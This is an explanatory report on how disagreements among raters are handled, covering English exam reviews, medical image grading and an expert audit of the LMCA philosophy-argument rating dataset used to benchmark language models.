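Raters may still disagree after they have withdrawn their errors. The traditional way to handle this in machine learning is to combine their ratings into one label that is treated as correct. The alternative, called *perspectivism*, is to keep all the ratings.

*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) argues for keeping individual ratings. An argument's quality depends partly on its audience, so several assessments may be valid, and a single label hides the views of minorities. The paper reviews 103 datasets of rated arguments and finds that only 24 include the individual ratings. In three datasets, the researchers had excluded raters who disagreed with the others.

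The strongest objection to keeping every rating is that it also keeps the mistakes. In the VariErr data, 15% of the labels were ones no annotator would defend a few months later, and it would be wrong to call those perspectives. The perspectivist paper concedes in a footnote that not all disagreement comes from subjectivity. Its researchers also disagreed about how to categorise datasets on fallacies, and they responded by clarifying their guidelines. They needed one answer for that task, as a teacher does when deciding whether to pass or fail a student.

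Perspectivists can answer that needing one decision is no reason to throw away the individual ratings, since they can be averaged later but can't be recovered from an average. If Expert A gives an AI answer 4 for boundaries and Expert C gives it 2, the average of 3 reflects neither expert's rule, and a developer who sees only the 3 won't know that adding a disclaimer would satisfy C.

Perspectivists have the better case about what to store. Keeping individual ratings and reasons is easy, and a project can still let raters withdraw their errors and combine the remaining ratings by a stated rule when it needs a decision. Defenders of a single label are right that some sincere disagreements deserve less weight than others. A referee who rejects a paper because its author is young, and sincerely thinks this is a good reason, would accept that explanation again a month later. Under the VariErr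 rule, the rating would then count as legitimate variation, so someone other than the referee must be able to overrule the rating.

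## Second marking, adjudication and appeals in practice

Schools and hospitals often have to settle a disputed rating because a student needs a grade or a patient needs treatment. English school exams are an unusually well-documented example. After reviews, exam boards changed about 200,000 marks from the summer 2025 exams. They also check markers during marking, under the supervision of Ofqual, the exam regulator.

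### How exam boards monitor markers

Before marking begins, senior examiners choose some students' answers and give each one a *definitive mark*. The exam board mixes these *seeds* in with a marker's ordinary work, typically about one answer in twenty. The marker doesn't know which answers are seeds. If her mark differs from the definitive mark by more than an allowed amount, the *tolerance*, the board may give her guidance, retrain her or stop her from marking. The tolerance depends on the subject and the type of question, and is meant to cover honest differences between equally skilled examiners.

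Seeds work like the secure items described earlier, except that the definitive mark can be wrong. One or more senior examiners choose it, and boards keep no formal record of how they chose it. In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira note that this mark is suspect when most markers choose a different one. A marker who notices something the senior examiners missed could be sent for retraining because their mark differs from the definitive one.

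Rhead and colleagues used 16.4 million marks from summer 2017, nearly all of them for seeds (responses that already had a definitive mark), to estimate how often students get the grade that definitive marks would have given them. For each question, they calculated the mean and variance of the differences between markers' marks and the definitive mark. They added these up over all the questions to estimate the likely error in a student's total and the chance that it would move the student across a grade boundary. The probability of getting the definitive grade was 0.96 for one mathematics qualification but 0.52 for one in English language and literature. In every qualification, more than 95% of students would get the definitive grade or the one next to it.

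The 0.52 for English depends on how wide the grades are as well as on the marking, so it doesn't mean that markers are wrong half the time. Suppose the errors in students' totals average zero and have a standard deviation of 4 marks. If a grade is 10 marks wide, a student in the middle of it has a 79% chance of getting that grade, and a student one mark above its lower boundary has a 59% chance. If the grade were 20 marks wide, the student in the middle would have a 99% chance. An exam that spreads students out more has wider grades, so its grades are more reliable with the same markers.

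The calculation also treats every departure from the definitive mark as an error. Maths questions usually have one right mark, but an essay may have several reasonable ones. Rhead and colleagues couldn't allow for this because boards record only one mark per seed. Marking could also look better than it is, because senior examiners may choose seeds that are easy to mark and markers may remember a seed they have seen before.

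Markers in England seem to agree about as often as markers elsewhere. In studies from several countries, exact agreement on six-mark questions and essays ranged from 46% to 75%, and the English figures were within that range. Ofqual cites such comparisons to defend the exam system. They show that essays are hard to mark everywhere, but that does not help a student who receives the wrong grade.

### Changing a mark only when it is wrong

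A student unhappy with a mark can ask the school to request a review, in which another examiner looks at the original marking. Reviewers used to make many small changes. According to Ofqual's *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015), more than 80% of the changes in 2014 were within the tolerance, so reviewers were probably often replacing one reasonable mark with another.

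Since 2016, reviewers have been allowed to change a mark only if it contains a *marking error*. Ofqual's *GCE Qualification Level Guidance* defines this as a mark "which could not reasonably have been awarded" given the student's answer, the mark scheme (the exam's rubric) and the board's procedures. The reviewer goes through each question in this order:

1. Correct any administrative error, such as an unmarked answer.
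2. If the question has only right and wrong marks, correct a wrong one.
3. If the question requires judgment, correct any mistake that doesn't involve judgment.
4. Decide whether the examiner's judgment was unreasonable, for instance because it was far too strict or ignored a point that any competent examiner would have credited. If so, re-mark the answer as far as necessary.
5. Otherwise, leave the mark alone.

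If the original mark is 12 and the reviewer would have given 14, the 12 stands as long as it was reasonable. The reviewer shouldn't consider whether 14 would be more appropriate. This is the defensibility test from the start of the report, and it applies only to how the examiner used the mark scheme. If the mark scheme is bad, the board is supposed to deal with that separately. The reviewer must record reasons, and the school can appeal if it thinks the marking or the review contained an error.

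Ofqual's *Reflections on our review of marking consultation facts and figures* (2016) explains why the rule against replacing one reasonable mark with another on review is meant to be fair. Suppose 12 and 14 are both reasonable marks for an essay, and a student needs 13 for the next grade. Two students write equally good essays and both get 12. If only one asks for a review and the reviewer raises the mark to 14, they end up with different grades for work of the same quality.

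Schools tend to request reviews for students just below an important grade boundary, as Ofqual's *Summer Series Symposium* (2016) shows. A small increase in marks then raises the grade, while a small decrease rarely lowers it. Some teachers called this a "one way bet". However, boards charge a fee if the grade doesn't change, which favours schools and families that can afford to lose the money.

#### The experiment behind the rule

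Before changing the rule, Ofqual had 32 senior examiners go back over students' exam papers ("scripts") that had been through a review in 2014. The scripts came from three exams. Ofqual compared four procedures:

- an ordinary review, in which the examiner saw the original marks and comments
- a review with a tolerance, in which Ofqual ignored changes of up to two or three marks
- a blind re-mark by one examiner
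- blind re-marks by two examiners, who then discussed any differences and agreed on a mark

To measure accuracy, Ofqual estimated each script's "true score" by averaging all its blind re-marks. Two examiners who discussed their marks came closest, matching the true score exactly on 28% of scripts and coming within two marks on 86%, compared with 18% and 74% for the original marks. Ordinary review came second, about 5 or 6 percentage points behind. A single blind re-mark and a review with a tolerance were both less accurate than ordinary review, and a tolerance of three marks did worse than a tolerance of two.

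The comparison somewhat favours discussion, because the marks the pairs discussed were also included in the average used as the true score. Ofqual also didn't test simply averaging each pair's marks. Two markers are more reliable than one, so the discussion itself may have added little.

The results only partly support the rule Ofqual adopted. They are a good reason to reject a fixed tolerance, since even a one-mark change can correct a real mistake. But they also show that ignoring small differences makes marks less accurate, and the new rule ignores such differences whenever the original mark was reasonable. Ofqual gave up some accuracy for students who request reviews so that these students wouldn't have an advantage over those who don't.

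#### Objections

Some critics say reviewers rubber-stamp the original marks, and seeing those marks does influence examiners. In a 1979 study that Ofqual cites, senior examiners' marks differed from the originals by an average of 2.74 when they could see the originals and 5.51 when they couldn't. However, Ofqual's own experiment suggests that hiding the marks isn't an improvement if only one person re-marks the script. The original examiner's comments may help a reviewer notice things that a new reader would miss.

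The rule is fair between students who complain and students who don't, but it also leaves marks dependent on which examiner a student happens to get. Suppose any mark from 12 to 16 is reasonable for an essay, and the grade boundary is 14. A student with a strict examiner gets 12, a student with a lenient one gets 16, and both marks must stand.

Ofqual could reply that reviews can't solve this, because most unlucky students never ask for one. Helping only those who do would make grades depend on who asks for a review as well as on who marked the essay. This is a good reply, but it makes the original marking much more important. If a student can't challenge a reasonable but harsh mark, the exam board should make such marks rare, for instance by having two people mark every essay near a grade boundary.

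### What reviewers actually do

Howard and Black (2017), in *Evaluation of Reviews of Marking and Moderation 2016*, tested whether reviewers followed the new rule in its first year. They collected 175 reviewed scripts from several boards' exams in mathematics, biology and English literature. For each exam, a panel of two experienced reviewers and two outside subject experts worked out what the marks should have been under the rule, first alone, then in pairs, then as a group of four. The outside experts' job was to keep asking whether the original mark contained an error.

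| Result of the real review | Share of scripts |
| --- | --- |
| Same mark as the panel | 28% |
| Rightly changed the mark, but to a different one from the panel's | 38% |
| Changed a mark that the panel would have left alone | 20% |
| Left a mark that the panel would have changed | 2% |
| No comparison possible, because the panel couldn't agree | 13% |

These figures make reviewers look worse than they are, because Howard and Black deliberately chose few scripts whose marks had stayed the same. Even so, Ofqual's *Distinguishing between marking errors and differences of opinion* (2017) is too generous in stating that reviewers followed the rules in a "clear majority" of the sampled cases. For whole scripts, that is true only if you count the 38% in which the reviewer was right to change the mark but, according to the panel, chose the wrong new one.

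Reviewers erred mostly in the student's favour. The reviewer and the panel changed the mark in opposite directions on 16 scripts, and on 12 of these the reviewer raised it. In a survey of about 1,250 reviewers, around half said they would give a student the benefit of the doubt even if the original examiner hadn't. Only 64% had received any training for reviews.

Of the 22 scripts on which the panel couldn't agree, 20 were in English literature. Many mixed good points with irrelevant or mistaken ones. Some examiners ignored the bad points and credited the rest, while others thought the bad points undermined the whole answer. Four experts with plenty of time couldn't settle this, so it would be odd to say the original examiner made an error. The rule handles such cases well because it doesn't require anyone to find the right mark.

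Exam boards were slow to adapt. Schools Week's *Ofqual cracks down on exam board reviewers' marking changes* quotes the regulator as disappointed that boards had not done enough to end the old practice. Ofqual's *Notice of Intention to impose a Monetary Penalty* accuses one board, Pearson, of knowingly giving reviews to examiners who had been involved in the original marking.

Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) gives the latest annual figures for GCSEs, which students usually take at 16, and AS and A levels, which they take at 17 or 18. Of 6.5 million grades in summer 2025, schools challenged 4.6% and exam boards changed 1.1%. Challenging a grade still carries little risk of lowering it. About 30% of the changes to GCSE marks were decreases, but 24% of the challenged GCSE grades went up and fewer than 0.1% went down.

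Boards left 63% of reviewed GCSE marks and 56% of reviewed AS and A level marks unchanged. Another 16% of the GCSE marks and 19% of the AS and A level marks changed by a single mark. In mathematics, a one-mark change probably corrects an error. On an essay paper, 14 is unlikely to be unreasonable if 15 is right, so some reviewers may still be substituting their own judgment. Reviewers changed the mark in half of the 370 reviews of one A level philosophy paper, but in only a fifth of the reviews of one history paper. The philosophy paper could have had more marking errors, or its reviewers could have been readier to make changes.

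Few schools appeal after a review. Schools Week's *Number of exam grades challenged declines by 18 per cent* reports that in 2024–25, 1,165 appeals about GCSEs changed 500 grades, and 770 appeals about AS and A levels changed 215.

In a summary published by EdCentral, Dennis Sherwood, a critic of Ofqual, says that reviews in 2024 found 220,000 marking errors. That is roughly the total number of changed marks, and Howard and Black's results give reason to doubt that every change corrected an error. Sherwood also wants Ofqual to publish marking-consistency figures regularly, which is a good idea because reviews reveal little about marking in general. Schools choose which marks to challenge, whereas seeds cover nearly every marker.

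### Discussion among medical specialists

Doctors grade photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. In *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards* (2018), Jonathan Krause and colleagues compared two ways of settling disagreements about the grade. One was a majority vote of ophthalmologists, and the other was *adjudication*, in which retinal specialists graded each image separately and then discussed their differences until they agreed.

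The ophthalmologists' majority vote found only 84% of the cases that the specialists had agreed were moderate or worse disease, and correctly cleared 98% of the other images. The two methods gave different grades for 193 images. Missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that are among the first signs of the disease, caused 36% of these differences. Another 20% involved flaws in the image, and 16% involved misclassified bleeding.

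The missed microaneurysms are a good argument for discussion. If two doctors overlook a faint red dot and a third sees it, the third would lose a vote but could point out the dot in a discussion. Discussion can help in the same way when a rater overlooks a paragraph in a philosophical text, but most philosophical disagreements don't arise because someone missed something.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discussion. The voters were ophthalmologists and those who discussed were retinal specialists, so some of the difference probably comes from expertise. The specialists' agreed grades were also the reference rating, so they were right by definition.

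Mike Schaekermann and colleagues provided better evidence in 2019 by checking whether separate panels would reach the same conclusions. Five panels of three retinal specialists graded the same 499 images. One panel met in person, while the other four used an online tool to review images and leave comments at different times. The online panels' grades agreed closely with the in-person panel's, with weighted kappas of 0.92 to 0.96. Two of the online panels also had to record specific features of each image, and they resolved their disagreements in fewer rounds. This supports the idea that asking graders separately what they see in an image makes discussion easier.

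Other researchers have questioned whether medical images always have one right answer. In 2023, David Stutz and colleagues studied photographs of skin conditions for which dermatologists had listed several possible diagnoses. They found that reducing these lists to a single correct diagnosis, and ignoring the remaining uncertainty, led evaluations to overstate the performance of AI systems.

### Correcting another rater's work

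A second rater can also edit the first rater's work instead of starting again. Parker Riley and colleagues tried this with machine translation in *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025). In the standard procedure, an annotator marks each error in a translation and records its type and seriousness. Riley and colleagues added a second stage, in which an annotator reviewed existing marks and could change or delete them or add new ones. The existing marks came from the same annotator, another person or an automatic system.

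The second stage improved the annotations, mostly because annotators found errors missed the first time. They probably had more attention for these because the obvious errors were already marked.

A good way to test whether a second annotator defers to the first set of marks is to plant some false error marks and see how many she deletes. If she keeps 30% of the planted marks but would have marked only 5% of those passages as errors when working alone, the existing marks are influencing her a lot. This is a better test than counting the missed errors she finds, because she could add three of those and still leave two false marks in place out of deference. It is also better than counting how many of the original marks she keeps, because most of them may be right.

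Editing therefore suits tasks where raters err mainly by missing things, such as mistranslated words. It is riskier when the second rater has to judge how serious something is, because the text gives her less reason to depart from the first rater's opinion.

### Ways to end a disagreement

| Rule | When it works well | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | Scores scatter randomly around a sensible value | One rater's plain mistake still affects the result |
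| Majority | Raters choose between a few labels and err independently | The only rater who noticed something loses |
| Senior decision | The rubric is unclear and someone has the authority to interpret it | The senior person's mistakes and tastes become the standard |
| Discussion | Raters have overlooked things that they can show each other | A confident or senior rater may prevail without better reasons |
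| Leaving it open | Several ratings are still defensible after the raters have corrected their errors | Nobody gets a decision |

Suppose three philosophers score a critique 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. The average is 0.43, and the majority puts the critique below 0.5. If the most senior philosopher decides, the result could be any of the three scores. If the philosopher who gave 0.8 had missed a paragraph, a discussion would probably lower that score and the average. If all three had read everything and disagreed about how much an unsupported objection is worth, the most honest result would be "0.2 to 0.8, depending on the standard".

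It usually makes sense to combine rules by discussing the ratings to remove errors, then averaging them if someone needs a single number. Nobody should have to give in just to end the discussion. Forcing a consensus would have hidden how much Cooper and colleagues' experts still disagreed about the housing critique after discussing it.

Exam boards use different rules when a second examiner marks a long answer as a check. Rhead and colleagues report that in one approach, the second examiner is always senior and gives the final mark. In another, the student gets the higher mark unless the two are too far apart. If the marks are 12 and 14, the student gets 14, while an equally good student whose answer was marked only once gets 12 or 14, depending on which examiner marked it. The appeal rule exists to prevent this kind of advantage.

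Adjudicators need a default for when they can't agree. The English appeal rule keeps the original mark, which is simple but favours whichever examiner marked first. Averaging the reasonable marks would avoid this, but students would again have a reason to request a review whenever they suspected their examiner had been strict.

### When re-checking inflates agreement

Correcting ratings can make them better while making agreement statistics useless. This happens if researchers calculate agreement after telling raters to reduce their differences.

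In *Peers4U*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system in which AI-generated classmates discuss maths with young children. Two experts scored the classmates' opening messages from 1 to 5 for how appropriate they were. The experts then met to discuss every message on which their scores differed by more than a point, and adjusted the scores until no gap was larger than that. This procedure guarantees that 100% of the final scores are within one point of each other, even if the experts still disagree.

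Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting agreement from before the meeting. The experts had given 65% of the messages the same score and 97% scores within one point of each other, with a weighted kappa of 0.466. The meeting can therefore have changed only about eight of the 266 independently rated messages. In a study with more disagreement, agreement measured after such a meeting could look perfect even if it had been weak before.

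A less obvious problem arises when people re-check only the items on which they disagree with an AI judge. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) tested whether AI models refuse impossible programming requests, such as requests to use a software package that doesn't exist. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the models' answers. To validate it, the researchers labelled 138 answers without seeing its labels, then re-examined every disagreement. They report 94% agreement and a kappa of 0.91, both calculated after this second look.

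To see how this can mislead, suppose a person and an AI judge each label 200 answers as acceptable or unacceptable. Each is right about 180 of them, and their mistakes are independent:

| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person right | 162 | 18 |
| Person wrong | 18 | 2 |

The person and the judge agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 164 of the 200 answers, or 82%. The person then re-examines the 36 disagreements. She corrects all 18 of her own mistakes, but she also changes six labels that were right, because the judge's label persuades her. Agreement rises to 188 answers, or 94%, although the judge is still right about only 90% of the answers.

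Her labels have improved, with 192 now right instead of 180. But all eight remaining mistakes match the judge's, so each one counts in the judge's favour. It is also unfair to compare the 94% with people's scores, because a colleague as accurate as the judge would have agreed with her original labels only 82% of the time.

Agreement can be inflated even if she never gives in to the judge. Suppose they make 20 mistakes each, as before, but 12 of them are on the same answers. They agree at first on 184 answers, or 92%. She then re-examines the 16 disagreements and gets every one right. Agreement rises to 96%, while the judge's accuracy is still 90%. Agreement is higher than accuracy because the 12 shared mistakes, which she never re-examined, still count as agreement.

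It isn't clear how much this affected Dasu and colleagues' result. They disagreed with the judge on eight answers, so they didn't simply defer to it. They also labelled 30 answers on a separate question, about how the fabrications appeared in the code, without seeing the judge's labels. They agreed with the judge on 29, but that is a small sample and a different task.

Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting the agreement between the original labels, as Zheng and colleagues did, and by re-checking some of the agreements too. In the example with shared mistakes, a random 50 of the 184 agreements would contain about three of the 12 hidden errors. The person should re-examine those 50 together with the disagreements, without knowing which are which or what label the judge gave.

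## A complete audit in philosophy and AI strategy

The experts who disagreed about the housing critique were auditing their own ratings. Cooper and colleagues had collected 951 critiques of arguments about ethics, decision theory, politics, AI safety and other subjects, and wanted to use them to measure how well language models judge reasoning. There was no answer key, so a model's score would mean little unless the human ratings were good. Several people therefore rated the same random sample and discussed it for about a working day, and the team kept the ratings from before and after the discussion. The team later named the dataset Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA).

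### Why rate arguments instead of conclusions

Nobody can look up whether utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most well-being, is correct. Cooper and colleagues think people can still judge an argument about it, especially when the context is fixed. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, and Bob objects that the theory fails if the universe contains infinite well-being. His objection is reasonable, but it would be nearly irrelevant if Alice had said she was only talking about finite cases. Two people can agree on both points even if only one of them accepts utilitarianism. Philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but opponents often agree on which arguments matter.

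The raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What the rater asks |
| --- | --- |
| Centrality | How much would the argument suffer if the claims under attack were false? |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true? |
| Clarity | Can a careful reader pin down what it means? |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing? |
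| Single issue | Does it stick to one objection? |
| Overall | How good is it, all things considered? |

Centrality times strength measures how far the critique refutes the whole argument. If the product is 0.25, someone who had been certain of the conclusion should now be 75% confident. The rater starts with this product and adjusts it for insight, clarity, mistakes and padding to get the overall score.

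In the rubric's AI example, someone argues that perfect memory makes AI systems potentially very dangerous. A critic describes a harmless system that remembers a lot, and concludes that perfect memory doesn't necessarily make a system dangerous. The critique is fairly strong if the example works, but its centrality is very low because the original claim was only that such systems could be dangerous.

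#### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers hold that facts alone can't establish what anyone ought to do. One argument in the dataset claims to bridge this gap between "is" and "ought":

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie has a moral duty to marry Madeline.
2. Whatever Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry her.

One critique's objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes and could be true even if nobody had any obligations. Three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Another critique's objection is that the "ought" is in the second premise, which guarantees that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same raters gave that critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

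Claude Opus 4, a model that Anthropic released in 2025, gave the mistaken critique a score of 0.9. In its justification, it wrote that the first premise describes a belief, but then treated the belief's content as a hidden "ought". An assessor can reject that score by asking whether the first premise could be true in a world without obligations, which doesn't require a view on whether the is-ought gap can be bridged.

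The scores for the second critique are more open to dispute. A defender of the argument could reply that the second premise describes Aunt Dahlia's reliability, which is a fact about her, even if an obligation follows from it. The reply may well fail. But a score of 1 means the critique refutes the argument, and the raters who gave that score may share a view about what counts as a factual claim.

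### How the audit worked

1. The team drew 52 critiques of 19 arguments at random. Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld, Chi Nguyen and Alexander Kastner rated all of them, Lukas Gloor rated 43 and Lukas Finnveden 23, so each critique had four to six raters.
2. Nobody saw anyone else's ratings at this stage.
3. Cooper, who had rated nearly the whole dataset, double-checked most of her ratings in the sample. She still hadn't seen her colleagues' ratings, but she could consult the verdicts of the best AI judges.
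4. The raters discussed their differences in two meetings that lasted seven to eight hours in total, and in writing. The instructions were to change a rating only for reasons to do with the argument or critique, not merely because others disagreed.
5. The team preserved the original ratings alongside the revised ones.

Cooper didn't know which critiques were in the sample when she first rated them, so her first ratings should be typical of her work. The other raters usually knew, and may have taken more care than they normally would.

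#### Measuring the distance between two sets of ratings

To compare a rater with a reference rating, Cooper and colleagues take the absolute difference on each dimension and add the differences up with these weights:

distance = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

Each term is the gap between the two ratings or, for centrality times strength, between the two products. If the reference rater scores clarity below 0.5, the distance uses only overall and clarity, weighted equally, because someone who can't tell what a critique means can't reliably rate the rest.

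For the housing critique, Oesterheld's overall score was 0.13 and Kastner's 0.70. Their products differed by 0.50, correctness by 0.10 and clarity by 0.03, and the other dimensions matched:

0.5 × 0.57 + 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.40

The distance is smaller than the 0.57 gap in overall scores because the raters agreed about the easy dimensions. Hardly anyone disputes that a four-sentence critique is clear and has no dead weight. So the average distance can be 0.06 even when the scores that matter most differ by 0.08 or 0.09.

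#### What discussion changed

The table shows how far each person's ratings were, on average, from the final average of all the raters. Each range runs from the closest rater to the most distant.

| | The 23 critiques that all six rated | All 52 critiques |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First ratings | 0.064 to 0.149 | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Final ratings | 0.044 to 0.065 | 0.058 to 0.069 |

People who spend a day trying to resolve their differences will usually end up closer together, whether or not they are right. Cooper's double-check is better evidence, because she did it before hearing her colleagues' views. Her ratings were 0.123 from the final average before the check and 0.077 after it. She thought most of the benefit came from looking again and little from the AI judges' verdicts.

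Part of that improvement may be an artefact. Even if double-checking had only replaced her scores with equally noisy ones, the new scores would be closer to the final average, because that average includes them and not the old ones. With four equally noisy raters, independent errors and no further changes, this effect alone would reduce the distance from 0.123 to about 0.095. The rest of the fall, to 0.077, is harder to explain unless she corrected real mistakes. The team has the data to settle this by comparing both sets of her ratings with her colleagues' first ratings.

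### What the experts disagreed about

Discussion narrowed nearly all the large disagreements to a gap of at most 0.3 between any two raters. This is a generous standard, since it counts ratings of 0.3 and 0.6 as a resolved disagreement. Three gaps stayed above 0.3. One was about the housing critique, and another was about how to read a text, where each side still found the other's reading implausible.

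The third was about an argument that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critic imagines one person born without legs and another whose legs the government removes at birth, and finds it odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Three raters gave this critique 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, while Cooper gave it 0.35. They disagreed about how compelling the example is, so pointing to an overlooked sentence would not have helped.

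Such clashes of intuition were much less common than disagreements about interpretation. The raters even debated the main conclusion of a blog post by Oesterheld. The post could be arguing that questions about one's own place in the world matter even to a pragmatist, or also arguing for pragmatism. An attack on its pragmatist assumption is much more central if the post is arguing for pragmatism.

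The rubric can turn a small difference of interpretation into a large difference in scores. Raters must judge an ambiguous argument mainly by the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. If a critique refutes one reading but misses another, a rater who finds both equally plausible should score it very low, while a rater who finds the second far-fetched can score it close to 1. Raters should choose an intermediate score when one reading is much more plausible than the other, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

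Vague critiques cause similar trouble. A model sometimes makes a good point and then adds a sentence that suggests it didn't understand the point. Raters have to decide whether to judge the words or the understanding they seem to show.

A point is *priced in* if anyone who would make the argument obviously knows it already. In the rubric's example, a critic responds to an argument for a policy by saying only that the policy could have downsides. That reply should probably get a strength of 0, since everyone knows policies can have downsides. The housing critique names a particular downside, and the raters never fully agreed on how far it was priced in.

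Raters also have to decide what background knowledge to assume. One argument compares choosing a deaf embryo with deafening a newborn baby. Its critic relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off, which choosing an embryo arguably doesn't. Many people find that view attractive, but philosophers have raised serious objections to it. The critique deserves a fairly high score if raters consider only its initial appeal, but a lower one if they also consider those objections. The team tried to balance the two, but didn't always agree on how.

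These problems support one part of the team's premise, that arguments are easier to judge in context. If the housing proposal had included its weighting of free choice against equality, the raters would have had less to disagree about.

#### Centrality and strength trade off

Some disagreements disappear when the scores are combined. One argument in the dataset praises approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, partly because it frees them from strategic voting. A critic shows that it doesn't. Finnveden and Cooper scored the critique like this:

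| | Centrality | Strength | Product | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finnveden | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

They agreed about how much damage the critique does, but not about how to describe it. It can be read as a strong objection to the narrow claim about strategic voting, which is minor, or as a weaker objection to the broader case for approval voting, which matters more. This ambiguity is so common that Cooper and colleagues don't try to resolve it, and their distance measure uses only the product of the claim's importance and the objection's strength.

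The raters also sometimes found no concrete reason for a difference of less than 0.3 between two strength scores in the middle of the scale, from 0.2 to 0.8. Smaller differences near the ends, such as 0.01 against 0.1, usually had a reason. An assessor should therefore be slow to call a score of 0.5 unfair just because a colleague gave 0.3. Large gaps in correctness scores were the easiest to fix, because they often came from a careless estimate of how much of the critique was true.

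### How far to trust the audit

Measuring raters against the final average somewhat overstates their agreement, because the average includes their own scores. With four raters, each person's distance from the average is only three-quarters of their distance from the average of the other three. With six, it is five-sixths. Removing each rater's own scores from the average would raise the final distances from 0.058–0.069 to roughly 0.07–0.09. That is still close agreement, but the colleagues' scores also moved during the discussion, so they are not independent of the rater's.

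Comparisons with Cooper's first ratings avoid this problem, and they show that her three main colleagues did agree with her more than the best AI judge in 2025, GPT-5, did. Over all the critiques they had in common with her, the colleagues were 0.139, 0.151 and 0.159 away from her ratings. GPT-5 was 0.20 to 0.21 away on the same critiques.

A more serious limitation is that one person, Cooper, supplied nearly all the reference ratings, covering 946 of the original 951 critiques. On the critique about freedom, an AI judge that sided with her three colleagues would lose marks when scored against her. Her ratings also affect other people's research. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which trains models to avoid gambling with their own resources, tests the models' judgment of LMCA's human-written critiques against a single reference rater.

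Cooper also rechecked the ratings where she differed most from the strongest AI judges. This probably corrected some mistakes, but selective rechecking can also inflate agreement with AI judges. Her first ratings were preserved, so scoring models against them would show how much difference the rechecking made.

The raters were also collaborators, and most helped build the dataset. They may agree because they learned to apply the rubric consistently or, less reassuringly, because they share philosophical tastes. The form hid each critique's source, but the raters could often tell when a model had written it. They could probably also recognise their own team's writing, since Cooper and colleagues describe its style as distinct and say the team's long critiques are almost always strong. Those critiques may be strong because good philosophers wrote them, but the audit can't rule out favouritism.

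#### What an outside panel could show

Suppose four philosophers and four AI strategists who don't know the team rated the same 52 critiques. They would practise the rubric on other critiques first, and someone would rewrite all 52 in a uniform style to hide who wrote them. The useful comparison is between pairs of raters' first ratings:

| Two insiders | Two outsiders | One of each | Likely explanation |
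| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | The ratings depend little on who belongs to the team |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | The team has a house standard that outsiders don't share |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | The rubric relies on things the team never wrote down, or outsiders have more varied views |

The numbers are invented, except the 0.15 for insiders, which is about how far Cooper's colleagues were from her. In the second case, a model's score would partly measure how well it had learned the team's standard. The panel couldn't show whose standard is better, though its written reasons might reveal points the team had missed.

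A panel could also test the project's premise that rating arguments reduces subjectivity. Cooper and colleagues consider their results consistent with this premise, and they describe a critique whose strength the raters largely agreed on although they held opposite views about its conclusion. But the audit has no comparison group. Raters could state how confident they are in each argument's conclusion before they see any critiques. If they differ much more about the conclusions than about the critiques, the premise looks right. If they consistently give higher scores to critiques of conclusions they reject, rating arguments has only moved the original disagreement into the critique scores, where it is harder to see.

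### LMCA in 2026

By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 560 texts, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 ratings, as Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026). Cooper had rated all but 16 of the arguments. The counts imply that more than half of the arguments have no rating except hers, so the dataset still depends on one person almost as much as before.

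LMCA scoring has changed since the first paper. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, a model's score is now the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that even the best possible ratings would score about 85, because the human ratings are noisy. By the usual formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.72 between two equally noisy raters.

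A judge's overall severity doesn't affect a correlation, so a model can't raise its correlation by matching the average critique's score of a bit over 0.3. But it could still do fairly well across the whole dataset by recognising who wrote each critique, because the model-written critiques are mostly weak and the team's own long ones mostly strong. Comparing only critiques of the same argument would reduce this advantage when those critiques come from the same source, but in 2025 many of the texts had only one critique or only bad ones.

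LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. The other two parts, at 20% each, need no ratings of arguments:

- ACCoRD checks whether a model contradicts itself, for instance by giving a higher probability to "A and B" than to "A". The index uses 567 of these checks, all of which the researchers approved by hand.
- DTBench asks about the decision theory of situations in which an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents will do. Epoch AI reports that 407 of its questions have objectively correct answers, all of which a second expert checked.

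The estimated ceiling for the index is 91, since 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. On 10 August 2026 the highest score was 73.6, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The other two parts can contribute at most 40 points, so the model's LMCA score must have been at least 56. Cooper and colleagues report that the best scores on LMCA, which tests how well models reproduce experts' ratings of arguments, were still well below 85, whereas Claude Fable 5 correctly answered 98% of DTBench's decision-theory questions, which have right answers.

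The 2025 results are now out of date. GPT-5 led at the time, and extra reasoning made little difference to most models. When large errors counted heavily, only a few models did better than giving every critique the average score. Index scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and the researchers loosely estimate that models will approach the LMCA ceiling around August 2027. The audit's weaknesses will matter more then, because a model that notices a flaw every rater missed will lose marks for it, and such losses could be as large as the differences between models.

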